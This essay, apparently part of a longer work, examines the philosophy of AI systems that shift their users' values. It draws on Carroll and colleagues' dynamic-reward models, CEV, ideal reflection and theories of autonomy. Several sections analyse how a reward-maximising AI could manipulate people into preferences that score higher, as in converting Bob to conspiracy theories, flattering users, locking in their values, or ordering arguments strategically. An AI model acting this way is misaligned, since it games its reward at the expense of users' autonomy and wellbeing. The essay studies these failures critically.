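Cardiff University's blog post *Nudging for Changing Selves* describes a government that nudges someone into adopting a child. Once they love the child, they will approve of the nudge, so it passes the test, but surely the government has gone beyond its proper role. In *Nudging for changing selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) also objects that people in such cases approve of the nudge only because it has changed their values.

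Sunstein recognizes this danger and cites the end of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. He replies that the test still rules out nudges whose results people dislike. But this limits only clumsy influence, because an influence that reliably makes people like its results will always pass.

### An AI that changes its own judge

Carroll and colleagues expressed this difficulty mathematically. Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function scores the step. The goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total score. The reward function represents what the user wants and normally stays fixed.

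In the new model, a dynamic reward MDP, it can change:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states the world can be in and $A$ is the set of actions open to the AI. $\Theta$ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in, and each state $\theta$ has its own reward function. $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the score that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ gives to a step in which the AI takes action $a$ and the world goes from $s$ to $s'$. $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is the probability that the world and the person will next be in states $s'$ and $\theta'$. Since that probability depends on $a$, the AI's actions help determine which reward function the person will have next. A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as values, so the model covers more than value change.

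Each $\theta$ has a best policy. A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best for every $\theta$ the person could reach. Ruth's case is ambiguous if the policy that most pleases her as a campaigner differs from the one that most pleases her after she has left.

The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. If the AI does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Each version of Bob has firm views about both actions, even for times when he would be the other version.

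| Who is judging | Score for a step with conspiracy content | Score for a step with nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Conspiracist Bob | +100 | −100 |

The scores for doing nothing come from a second example, in the appendix, which Carroll and colleagues call mathematically identical to Bob's. If natural Bob gave a step of doing nothing a score of 0 instead of 10, the AI's best policy would still change at the same point.

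The total score is the sum of the scores over $H$ steps, and it depends on which version of Bob judges each step. Under "real-time reward", Bob as he is when the AI acts judges step $t$, using $R_{\theta_t}$. Under "final reward", Bob as he is at the end judges every step, using $R_{\theta_H}$. Under "initial reward", Bob as he was at the start judges every step, using $R_{\theta_0}$.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. Under real-time reward, the first piece of conspiracy content scores −100, because natural Bob is still the judge. Every later piece scores +100, because by then the judge is a conspiracy theorist. Two steps of influence therefore total 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, and three steps total 100, compared with 30. An AI that plans one or two steps ahead will leave Bob alone, while one that plans three or more will convert him.

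| Steps | Real-time reward: influence / nothing | Final reward: influence / nothing | Initial reward: influence / nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 / 10 | 100 / 10 | −100 / 10 |
| 2 | 0 / 20 | 200 / 20 | −200 / 20 |
| 3 | 100 / 30 | 300 / 30 | −300 / 30 |
| 10 | 800 / 100 | 1,000 / 100 | −1,000 / 100 |

Final reward favours converting Bob from the first step, since the only judge is Bob as the AI has changed him. Initial reward protects him however long the interaction lasts, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI meets him. In that case, his initial self gives +100 to every piece of conspiracy content and −100 to every step without it, so the best policy is to keep showing him that content.

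Carroll and colleagues prove that the result for real-time reward does not depend on these particular numbers. Their theorem covers simple cases in which a person has two possible reward functions and can never return to the original one after a change. An AI that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's average score afterwards could be higher than any average they could reach without it. Making the AI plan less far ahead is only a partial remedy. Clickbait earns reward immediately and damages users' trust later, so a short-sighted system will favour it. YouTube tried longer planning partly to get rid of clickbait, but longer planning can also let a system find slower strategies, such as making people addicted.

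Real-time reward can favour a change that nobody wants. In another example from the appendix, the original person gives the AI 5 points for each step in which it leaves them alone and 0 for each step in which it influences them. The influenced person gives 25 points for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. Both would rather be left alone. Yet over ten steps, leaving them alone earns 50 points, while influencing them until the last step and then stopping earns 185, because the influenced person gives more points for everything. A chatbot that just made Ruth easier to please would score well, even if neither the old Ruth nor the new one wanted that.

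Carroll and colleagues also match the objectives to common methods of training AI, although the matches depend on simplifying assumptions. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over a long period come closest to real-time reward, since people click on what they want at that moment. Chatbot developers often train on people's comparisons of finished answers. This resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after it may already have persuaded them, and it would help to explain flattery of the kind OpenAI found in its GPT-4o update. A developer who records what a user wants at the outset and then trains a system to deliver it over many conversations is using something like initial reward.

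### Eight choices of judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Each either rewards influence that looks undesirable in at least one example or makes the AI too cautious to be very useful.

| Objective | Whose values judge each step | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | The AI gains by moving people towards values that produce higher scores |
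| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so the AI may influence people as it likes |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI may lock those values in, or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had by then without the AI | The AI cannot help people improve on that course, and may still push them off it |
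| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, but the AI must leave their development as it would have been | It also excludes helpful influence, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that moment, with the AI looking one step ahead | Influence that pays at once remains attractive, and the AI becomes less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and the AI may still push people away from it |
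| ParetoUD | Every set the person could reach | Often only inaction satisfies all of them |

One candidate for the privileged set is what people would want if, among other things, they knew more and thought faster. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this "coherent extrapolated volition".

The danger with initial reward is "reward lock-in", in which an AI keeps a person tied to the values they had when it first learned them. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI first meets him and he later drifts back to his natural state by chance, the best policy by this measure is to convert him again, against his current wishes. Regularly asking him what he wants and updating the system may not free him, because as long as he is a conspiracy theorist he will keep asking for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. If he approves of his unhealthy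 patterns of thought when the system learns his preferences, it may go on encouraging them when he would otherwise have come to question them. Unlike the nobleman, who knew he was trying to lock in his own ideals, Charlie may not realize this is happening.

An AI that serves someone's initial values can still change those values, as in the case of the reluctant poet, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will turn against the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he no longer has that ambition and now scores every step at −10. The AI would follow the same policy if it went by the values he would have had without it. Under final reward, the best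 plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop, presumably so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of it all.

Carroll and colleagues consider pushing Derek into poetry undesirable. This is debatable, since he knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, and a friend who urged him to try it would not obviously have wronged him. It is much harder to defend keeping him at his desk for years after he has come to hate it.

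The eighth objective, Pareto-unambiguous desirability, avoids choosing between selves by requiring all of them to agree. The AI may follow a policy only if every self the person could become would score it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. If several policies qualify, the AI must choose one that could not be made better for one self without making it worse for another. The rule still permits some influence. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all think staying stuck would be worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

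Unanimity like Taylor's is rare. Natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy content and the poet vetoes the poetry, so in both cases the AI must do nothing. Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to often recommend inaction in real situations too. The rule also gives a veto to selves who may never exist. Suppose the AI could teach Bob to check his sources, and natural Bob would like that. Because the AI could also have turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, that possible self gets a veto too, and he might regard the lessons as indoctrination.

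It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a chatbot. If Ruth writes at eleven at night that she can't go on, silence will affect her too. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. They add that if a system has no unambiguously good action, its designers might ask whether they should build it. That advice is sensible for a system built to spread conspiracy theories, but applied to people, it would also have stopped the teacher from arguing with Martin.

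### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has energy, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is too tired to want it.

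Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's. People who were sure that the AI should leave Bob alone may well think that it should get Diana off the couch. Carroll and colleagues are less sure, since Diana may have good reasons for wanting peace and the trainer might be treating her like a child. But if the right answers do differ, no rule based only on the mathematical structure can get both cases right, because it will either leave Diana on the couch or turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Designers could write a separate rule for each case, but a general-purpose assistant will face far more cases than anyone could write rules for.

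One could object that the model leaves out too much. It doesn't record that the conspiracy theories are false, that exercise is good for Diana's health, or whether she bought the trainer for exactly this purpose. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete description might separate the two cases, but doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant and express it as scores. Both sides seem right. Corruption and growth can still be different things, but the example shows that telling them apart requires knowing how the influence works and whether the new outlook is any good. People's approval and disapproval at different times don't supply that information.

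Bob's case is easier to judge than Ruth's, largely because the theories are false. Somebody could describe Ruth as a worn-out woman who learned to look after herself, or as a committed woman whom a flattering machine talked out of her conscience. The old Ruth and the new Ruth would give the same scores under both descriptions, and neither has to include a false belief.

### Giving every self a vote

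Perhaps we should not look for a single judge. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a committee. Each self evaluates the options, and a rational choice combines these evaluations, giving each self a weight. This fits much ordinary behaviour. A woman of thirty with no interest in gardens may still hesitate to buy a flat without one if she expects to love gardening at sixty, and she may keep up the piano partly because it mattered to her at fifteen.

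The proposal works less well when an AI can choose which future selves will exist. Suppose Bob's earlier self has weight $w$ and his later self has weight $1 - w$. If the AI leaves him alone, both selves are natural Bob, and each step is worth 10. If it converts him, each step is worth $-100w + 100(1 - w)$, which equals $100 - 200w$. Conversion is worth more whenever $w$ is below 0.45. With equal weights, $w$ is 0.5, slightly above that threshold, so the AI leaves Bob alone.

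The AI can then make conversion more likely to win by producing a keener convert. If the later Bob scores each piece of content at 300 instead of 100, conversion wins whenever $w$ is below 0.725, so equal weights no longer prevent it. Even if his earlier self has nine-tenths of the weight, a convert who scores the content above 1,000 will outweigh it. A fanatical enough later self can prevail unless the earlier self has all the weight.

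An obvious fix is to put every self on the same scale, with 0 for the policy it likes least and 1 for the one it likes most. A self then gains no influence by being fanatical. If the AI leaves Bob alone, his only self is natural Bob, and the committee's score is 1. If it converts him, natural Bob gives 0, the convert gives 1, and the combined score is $1 - w$. Leaving Bob alone therefore wins whenever natural Bob's weight, $w$, is above zero. But Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, so the trainer must never nudge her either. More generally, if someone's present self likes being left alone best, no change can score higher than leaving them alone, so Martin's teacher would have had to leave him to his contempt.

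Another option is to give less weight to later selves that an AI has produced by improper means. This seems the most promising fix, but it requires a way to recognise improper means before anyone counts the votes. Someone also has to set the weights, and the new Ruth would presumably set them differently from the old Ruth.

None of this refutes Pettigrew's view as a guide to people's own decisions. When a woman wonders whether to have a child, nobody is designing her future preferences to settle the question. An AI that shapes people's preferences could design them for that purpose. In a later paper, *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) notes that changing preferences also raise questions about autonomy that philosophers have hardly considered.

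Recent work on AI has mostly kept the changing reward function and looked for better ways to control it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population whose values change. Kanwal and Tran stay closer to the single person and set limits on what the system may do instead of searching for one correct judge. Their system tries to increase a person's well-being over the whole interaction, using only policies that stay within those limits.

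One of Kanwal and Tran's limits is on conflict between a person's wants, goals, commitments and values. In their example, someone works longer hours to support their family until the work starts to harm the family, and a good system would help them bring the two back into line. Another limit is on regret, so that at the end the person does not strongly prefer another course that was readily available. Kanwal and Tran call this reflective endorsement, but they measure it from the person's final state, so it has the same weakness as final reward. Bob the contented conspiracy theorist would pass this test, so he would have to fail their other requirements, that changes rest on good evidence and involve no manipulation.

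Ruth might also meet the limit on conflict. Her year began with a painful conflict between her wish to rest and her commitment to the campaign. A chatbot could have eased it by helping her ask for six months off, or by wearing the commitment away. Either way, she would have ended the year with less conflict and few regrets.

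## What people would value after ideal reflection

Ruth judged the change both as a campaigner and after she left, each time without knowing very much. As a campaigner, she had no idea what a year of proper sleep would do for her. Since leaving, she has not reread the conversations that led her out, and she doesn't know how many people the campaign has turned away. Perhaps neither judgment should decide whether the change was an improvement. Many philosophers would instead ask what Ruth would think if she knew everything relevant, made no mistakes in reasoning and had as much time to think as she liked. On their proposal, the change was an improvement if she would approve of it under those conditions and a loss if she would not.

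Reflective endorsement is a modest version of ideal reflection that the real Ruth could attempt. Nobody has ever carried out the ideal version, so anyone who appeals to it is guessing what the result would be.

### From ideal observers to an AI

In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them vividly, and is impartial. Full-information accounts apply a similar idea to one person's good. According to Norlin's (1995) review of a critique by the philosopher Connie Rosati, these accounts hold that a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, in imagination as well as intellectually, her situation and the lives open to her.

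Richard Brandt (1979) counted a desire as rational if the person would still have it after vividly and repeatedly bringing the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual, ignorant self to want. The informed person would not need a map, for example, but might want their actual self to look for one. David Lewis (1989) held that something is a value if we would want to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), described people comparing general principles with their judgements about particular cases and revising either one until the two fit together, without relying on an all-knowing judge. He called the resulting state reflective equilibrium.

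Yudkowsky (2004) gave the best-known version of this idea for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He wanted a goal for a superintelligent machine that did not depend on its programmers having the right moral views. The machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where the predicted wishes of different people largely agreed.

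In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would do what he asked without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

The proposal also makes sense of a person whose own opinions conflict. In a 2021 essay on this family of views, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of Giovanni, who thinks it would be wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit. Giovanni also thinks it is fine to buy such a suit when the same money could save a child far away, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These three opinions can't all be right. If he noticed this, he would give one of them up, so his present opinions do not settle what he values. Like Fred, he is wrong by his own standards, without an outsider having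 to impose others.

This standard leaves room for moral growth, unlike judging a change by the values people held before it. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. Under this standard, their disgust counts for little if they would have lost it by learning more and thinking longer.

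### Values that nobody can look up

Carlsmith had treated something like this view as his best guess, but he came to doubt that it could supply an authoritative standard. His objection begins with a paperclip-making robot whose programmers have written its goal into one part of its memory. They can give the robot more knowledge and intelligence, then check that the goal is still the same. But they don't need ideal reflection to find out what the robot values, because they can read the goal.

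People have no separate entry in their heads that lists their values. Ruth feels pity for people sleeping outside, guilt, exhaustion, loyalty to her friends and a new liking for quiet Sundays, and each of these affects the others. Ideal reflection is supposed to turn them into a settled set of values. On this view, Ruth's real values are whatever reflection produces, so nobody can require reflection to leave them unchanged. A blow to the head would also change what she feels, so the proposal needs a way to tell reflection from damage.

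Ruth's ten years of weekends helping homeless people are good evidence that she cared about them, so one could argue that her case is clearer than this suggests. But they don't show how much that concern should weigh against her own peace of mind once the two conflict, which is what she has to decide. Fred's case was easy because he already wanted the diamond. Carlsmith suspects that the proposal is appealing partly because of cases like Fred's, where reflection only has to correct a mistake about means.

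Full information would also make Ruth very strange. No human brain could hold it all, so Carlsmith imagines a successor to himself with a galaxy-sized brain. The successor wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. It says that the patterns are probably not conscious and that it can't explain their appeal to him. Carlsmith is drawn to a world of happy puppies, but the successor tells him that choosing the puppies would be a dreadful mistake. He would agree if he became this being, but that doesn't help him decide whether to trust it. Likewise, someone deciding whether to put down a sick dog is unlikely to ask what the dog would want if it had a galaxy-sized brain.

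The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that full information may not be possible. To compare all the lives open to her, Ruth would have to know what it is like to live each one. But part of the experience of spending a whole life in an Amish community is not knowing any other way of living, and someone who remembers other lives cannot have that experience.

Yudkowsky expected that some extrapolated wishes would seem strange to us, and he proposed to measure this strangeness as "distance". At a short distance, a person would readily agree with their extrapolated wish if someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible. He thought distant selves should have more power to prevent things than to bring them about. For example, if our distant selves would probably love cheesecake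 for reasons we can't understand, we should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecake, but we needn't fill our lives with it now. This is a sensible precaution for a machine that could remake the world. It helps Ruth less, because she has to choose between campaigning and relaxing at home on weekends, and neither is obviously the more cautious choice.

### Who sets the rules of reflection?

Somebody also has to specify what ideal reflection involves. The rules for it could be independent of the person's attitudes, or they could come from the person's current attitudes or the ones they would have after reflecting. Carlsmith finds problems with all three options.

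The most natural rule that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes is that a person should have full information, because they would then have nothing more to learn about the world. But if knowing some of the facts doesn't tell people what to care about, knowing all of them won't either. Giovanni could know everything about suits and drowning and still have to choose which opinion to drop. Carlsmith supposes that he would decide the two cases differ after all, while another man might stop buying suits. Getting a definite answer requires more rules, such as that the person should be calm, imagine other people's lives vividly, or prefer simple principles. These rules favour some values over others. Requiring calm, for example, may weaken anger at injustice, and no neutral fact shows that calm people judge values better.

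Suppose instead that the ideal Ruth reflects in whatever way the real Ruth now trusts. The chatbot may have taught her what to trust. Even without a chatbot, people are often as torn about how to reflect as they are about what to value. It is also unclear why their views about reflection should outrank everything else they care about. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would disregard the wish to kill. But as Watson objected to Frankfurt, a wish about one's wishes is still only a wish. Most people will agree with Yudkowsky about Fred, but perhaps because murder is wrong and not because Fred's wish to outgrow his hatred has special authority.

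This option also makes it impossible to criticise the rules. If a man discovers that his favourite method of reflecting would make him stop loving his children, he has a reason to doubt it. But if his present trust makes the method correct, his doubt must be mistaken. Other people might trust a method that shuts out new information early and leaves them permanently deceived.

The remaining option is to use the rules that Ruth would choose after ideal reflection. This is circular, because nobody can find out what she would choose without first knowing how she should reflect. One could look for methods that anyone who had used them would choose again, but bad methods can easily pass this test. Elsa's cult could teach her that drugs are the only way to hear jazz properly, and she would then recommend drugs. Extra checks only postpone the problem. Ten copies of Ruth could spend a thousand years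 on every step, but a hundred copies could spend a billion, and Carlsmith finds no stopping point that isn't arbitrary.

Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He didn't mind, provided humanity ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". That is a reasonable attitude for an engineer, but it assumes people can recognise such a place without relying on the procedure.

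### The novel and the bliss machine

Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Carlsmith asks whether her ideal reflection should include reading it.

If ideal reflection should include reading the book, because full information covers the contents of every book, her altruism apparently rests on ignorance. If it shouldn't, somebody has to explain why she may leave out an accurate book. It isn't enough to say that the book would make her selfish, because the dispute is about whether that change would be a corruption. She now thinks of the book as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had shown her a better way to live.

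A defender might give the ideal reader a summary of the novel's arguments without its prose. If the summary left her unmoved, the prose must have done something the arguments could not. But vivid writing can move people without tricking them. People who know how many children die of malaria may start to care only when they read about one of them. Lewis's account also makes vivid imagination part of the test.

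Experiences can raise the same problem without any arguments. Carlsmith imagines a machine that produces bliss. Regular users conclude that time in the machine is the highest good because it gives their brains such strong reward signals, though of the same kind as those from travel, good food or love. A woman who values friendship and achievement above pleasure knows that the machine would change her mind. She doesn't know what she is missing if she stays out, but if she goes in, her new opinion may reflect either a discovery or an addiction.

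She could try the machine and then wait a year before judging it, as one might wait for a drug to wear off. But this assumes that the craving distorts her judgment, and time away doesn't necessarily improve judgment. For example, a widow who has spent a year getting over her marriage is not clearly a better judge of it than she was while her husband was alive.

### Would it have worked for any conclusion?

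Under one possible test for mind control, persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, whether or not its conclusion is good. If an orator can make an audience believe anything, the audience's agreement is evidence only of his skill. The volunteers' defenses of reversed survey answers look suspect by this test, since many of the volunteers would presumably have defended their real answers just as readily.

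Carlsmith thinks the test has some force, but he gives counterexamples in both directions. People's love for their hometown and family would fail the test, because they would have come to love another town or family in the same way. Yet hardly anyone calls this brainwashing. The egoist novel may work only with its particular message, in which case it would pass.

The usual reason for testing whether a method could persuade people of anything also doesn't apply here. On questions of fact, such a method is bad because its success doesn't depend on the truth. But the accounts that Carlsmith criticises define a person's values by the outcome of reflection, so on these accounts there is no independent truth about those values for good persuasion to follow.

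The test could still serve as a warning sign for AI, because developers can run it. They could have a chatbot try to persuade half of a group of tired volunteers to leave their campaigns and the other half to stay. If it succeeded equally well with both, its skill would explain more of its success than its reasons would. If it succeeded mainly in getting people to leave, the reasons for leaving might be better, or tired people might just like being told they can rest.

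### The order of the arguments

Even without any trickery, two versions of the same person might hear all the same honest arguments and finish with different values because they heard them in a different order. This is called path dependence, and it is common in ordinary life. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, and ends up living with her in Delaware, reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians.

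Ruth might read two honest books, one arguing that strangers have as strong a claim on her as her friends do, and the other that people who neglect themselves end up useless to everybody. If she reads the one about strangers first, she may take the other as advice on how to keep campaigning for another ten years. If she reads the one about self-neglect first, she may decide that living by the book about strangers would exhaust her, and put it aside.

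Write $f_A(v)$ for the values that someone with values $v$ has after considering argument $A$, and $f_B(v)$ for the same with argument $B$. The order makes no difference only if

$$f_B(f_A(v)) = f_A(f_B(v))$$

Full information doesn't guarantee this. Ten arguments can be presented in 3,628,800 different orders, too many for anyone to try them all on Ruth.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), a critical essay on coherent extrapolated volition, a reader applied this problem to AI. No human brain can hold everything, the reader wrote, so an AI that helps someone to "know more" has to choose what to tell them and in what order. Hearing a hundred heartwarming stories might make that person care more about others, while hearing a hundred stories of people treating each other badly might make them care less.

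Yudkowsky's machine would make such choices inside a prediction, whereas a chatbot makes them in real conversations. Ruth might ask her chatbot for the best arguments on both sides. It could give her five good, true arguments for staying and five for leaving, but begin with her health when she writes at eleven at night. As she reflects with it, it can also pursue one of her doubts and ignore another. If its developers trained it on users' approval, it might learn to favour whichever order leaves people feeling better.

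Human friends also make these choices when they help each other think, but Ruth has several friends, and they would probably start in different places.

### Many routes to the same value

Defenders of ideal reflection can use path dependence as a test by asking which values a person would reach by many different routes. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability in what someone would want "spread", and says that where it is large, the machine should leave options open and wait for people to decide. His essay *What I Think, If Not Why* describes overlaying the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species and acting on whatever has the most coherent support among them.

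Carlsmith grants that such agreement might settle a lot. He doubts that any remotely plausible ideal version of himself would want to torture cats or spend its resources on eating bricks, however much these versions disagreed about other things. If twenty copies of Ruth read different books in different orders and discussed them with different people, and eighteen would go back to the campaign in some form, then her present contentment probably came about in an unusual way. If the copies split evenly, there may be no fact about what Ruth would value after reflection, and her friends cannot use the standard to judge whether she has lost anything.

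But the routes have to be separate, because twenty conversations with the same chatbot might agree only because of the chatbot. Similarly, Armstrong said in the discussion of his essay that he would think the process itself flawed if ten trillion moral starting points led to only a thousand endpoints. A reader objected that good methods of finding a best solution often have far fewer endpoints than starting points. The reader has a point, but the objection also shows that we can't tell from agreement alone whether a method finds the right answer or pushes everybody the same way. Varying the method as well as the order would help, because different methods are less likely to share a bias.

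People might also agree on something terrible. In 2026, the essay *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* started a debate about whether cruel people would become kinder if they could learn anything, grow wiser and stop fearing for their power. The essay argues that nearly all of them would want a world of flourishing people. It concedes that human values might diverge radically under reflection, and its standard is low because it mainly compares the result with an empty future or one shaped by inhuman values.

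Some commenters thought that cruelty could survive ideal reflection. A zealot who wants sinners in hell because God commands it might drop the wish if he learned that there is no God. But another might have come to see hell as part of a just world, and would want it whether or not God existed. Nobody has tested either guess. If the second zealot's view survived every way of reflecting, an account that defines value by reflection would imply that his cruelty was right for him. Moral realists, who think moral truths don't depend on what anyone would approve of, could say that he was still wrong.

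### A hundred small steps

Another way to make ideal reflection less alien is to do it gradually. A person becomes slightly better informed or slightly more patient, looks at the result, and approves the next small change. At every stage, the person judging the change is much like the person it would produce. Much good reflection works this way, as did Daniel's weeks of listening to jazz.

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a case in which a person approves every step and the result is a disaster. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. He then hears that he could get the same amount for taking a pill that would lower his reluctance to murder by only 1%. He would still be very peaceful, and the money could save lives, so he accepts.

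Suppose that each Gandhi is comfortable with a successor who is at most five points less reluctant than he is. The original Gandhi plans to take five pills and stop at 95%. But the 95% Gandhi then decides about the sixth pill, and he is comfortable with going down to 90%. After twenty rounds of five pills, he has 100 million dollars and no reluctance left. Each Gandhi approved of his round before taking it, but the original Gandhi would have objected to the second round. Ruth's year might have gone the same way if she began by skipping one Saturday for her health, and each rested Ruth was comfortable with skipping one more.

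A defender could fairly reply that taking the pills isn't reflection, because they change Gandhi's brain without giving him any reason to care less about killing. Armstrong's essay is harder to dismiss because its steps come with arguments. A man who wants to be more altruistic extends his concern equally to all sentient creatures. He then finds no sharp line between sentient creatures and other living things, or between living things and objects, and ends up objecting to the destruction of any object. Yudkowsky commented that he would show an AI this chain as an example of how extrapolation should not work. He then imagined the AI asking him to name the first forbidden step and the general rule against it. Other readers disagreed about where the mistake was, with one blaming the first step and another the last.

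Gandhi could protect himself with a fence, a limit he commits to in advance. He might swear to take only five pills, or give his most precious possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Like the Russian nobleman's document, the fence gives the earlier self power over the later one. One of Armstrong's readers suggested a similar limit for AI: it would refuse to take a first step if the person would object to where the steps lead. The reader saw that this would also keep a committed racist as he was, and giving the earlier Martin a veto has the same problem.

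### Asking the ideal self for advice

Carlsmith ends by giving up the idea that ideal reflection defines what a person values. He would instead treat his possible ideal selves as advisers. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith replies that the friend could refuse to follow such a self. In his view, what someone would value under certain conditions is one more fact for them to respond to, and their response partly creates the values they will live by. Carlsmith says he has not fully worked this out.

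Treating reflection as evidence about what to value avoids many of the problems. A procedure for reflection can be useful without being perfect, and several procedures can disagree without contradiction. Yudkowsky recommended similar restraint in everyday life. He thought that someone who wants to help another person, Fred, should not go beyond conclusions that Fred would readily accept, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He did not apply the same limit to a superintelligent machine.

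But advice cannot settle the disagreement between Ruth and her friends. If the ideal Ruth would be appalled, the real one has a strong reason to think again, though she may still decide that she prefers her life as it is. She would also be weighing the advice with a mind that the chatbot spent a year helping to shape. She can reduce its influence by switching it off for a month while she rereads the conversations, visits the shelter, and talks to a friend who stayed and one who left. If she still wants her quiet Sundays after that, her friends can't say she hasn't thought about it, but they may still doubt that the wish is really hers.

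## Whether people remain the authors of their values

Ruth's friends suspect that the chatbot gave her the wish for quiet Sundays, however sincerely she holds it now. To answer them, she would have to show that she played some part in the change. Philosophers treat this as a question about autonomy, which means governing one's life by values that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the usual requirements for autonomy into two groups. Competency conditions cover abilities such as rational thought and self-control, while authenticity conditions are supposed to ensure that the values belong to the person. Frankfurt looked for authenticity in how a person's present desires fit together, so he could accept as authentic even a character that a manipulator had made from scratch. On historical accounts of autonomy, it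 also matters how the person came to have those desires.

### Learning where a value came from

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) grants at the outset that nobody is self-made. Parents, schools and friends help to explain everyone's values, and the task is to say which values are still a person's own. Christman's answer has three parts, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out before criticising them. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

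1. They did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention.
2. Their lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Their reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Suppose Karl admires soldiers and learns that his school picked hundreds of heroic films to give its pupils that admiration. If he would have objected had he noticed at the time, his admiration fails the test. If he wouldn't have minded, it passes, unless hypnosis or self-deception explains why he wouldn't have minded.

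In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) admitted two problems. Irrelevant accidents, such as Karl's mood on the day he finds out, can affect what people would do in an imagined situation. People can also value a result but hate how they got it. Christman's example is someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates what a crotchety old teacher put them through.

A 2009 version of the test, which Quante (2012) quotes in full in *Autonomous by default*, handles the pianist's case better. In this version, a value counts as a person's own if they would not feel alienated from it when reflecting on it at length and in a variety of conditions, knowing how it arose and with nothing distorting the reflection. Being alienated means feeling and judging that the value has no place in an "acceptable autobiographical narrative". The pianist can accept the piano as part of her life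 story while seeing her teacher as the villain. She can also have mixed feelings about the piano, since the test doesn't require wholehearted approval.

Quante objects that alienation comes in degrees. The test is too demanding if any discomfort counts, since ordinary people live with a good deal of inner conflict, but if only deep alienation counts, it excludes only people too divided to give others a minimally settled account of who they are. Quante would rather presume that people are autonomous and look for specific reasons to doubt it. That seems fair to Ruth, because her friends would have to point to something in the conversations that casts doubt on whether the wish is hers, and could not just insist that she prove it is.

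### Ann, Beth and the brainwashers

Alfred Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the best-known argument that the history of a person's values matters. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours every day and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she has decided that other things matter more. Their dean wants more work out of Beth and hires brainwashers, who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up eager to work and endorses her new life as fully as Ann endorses hers.

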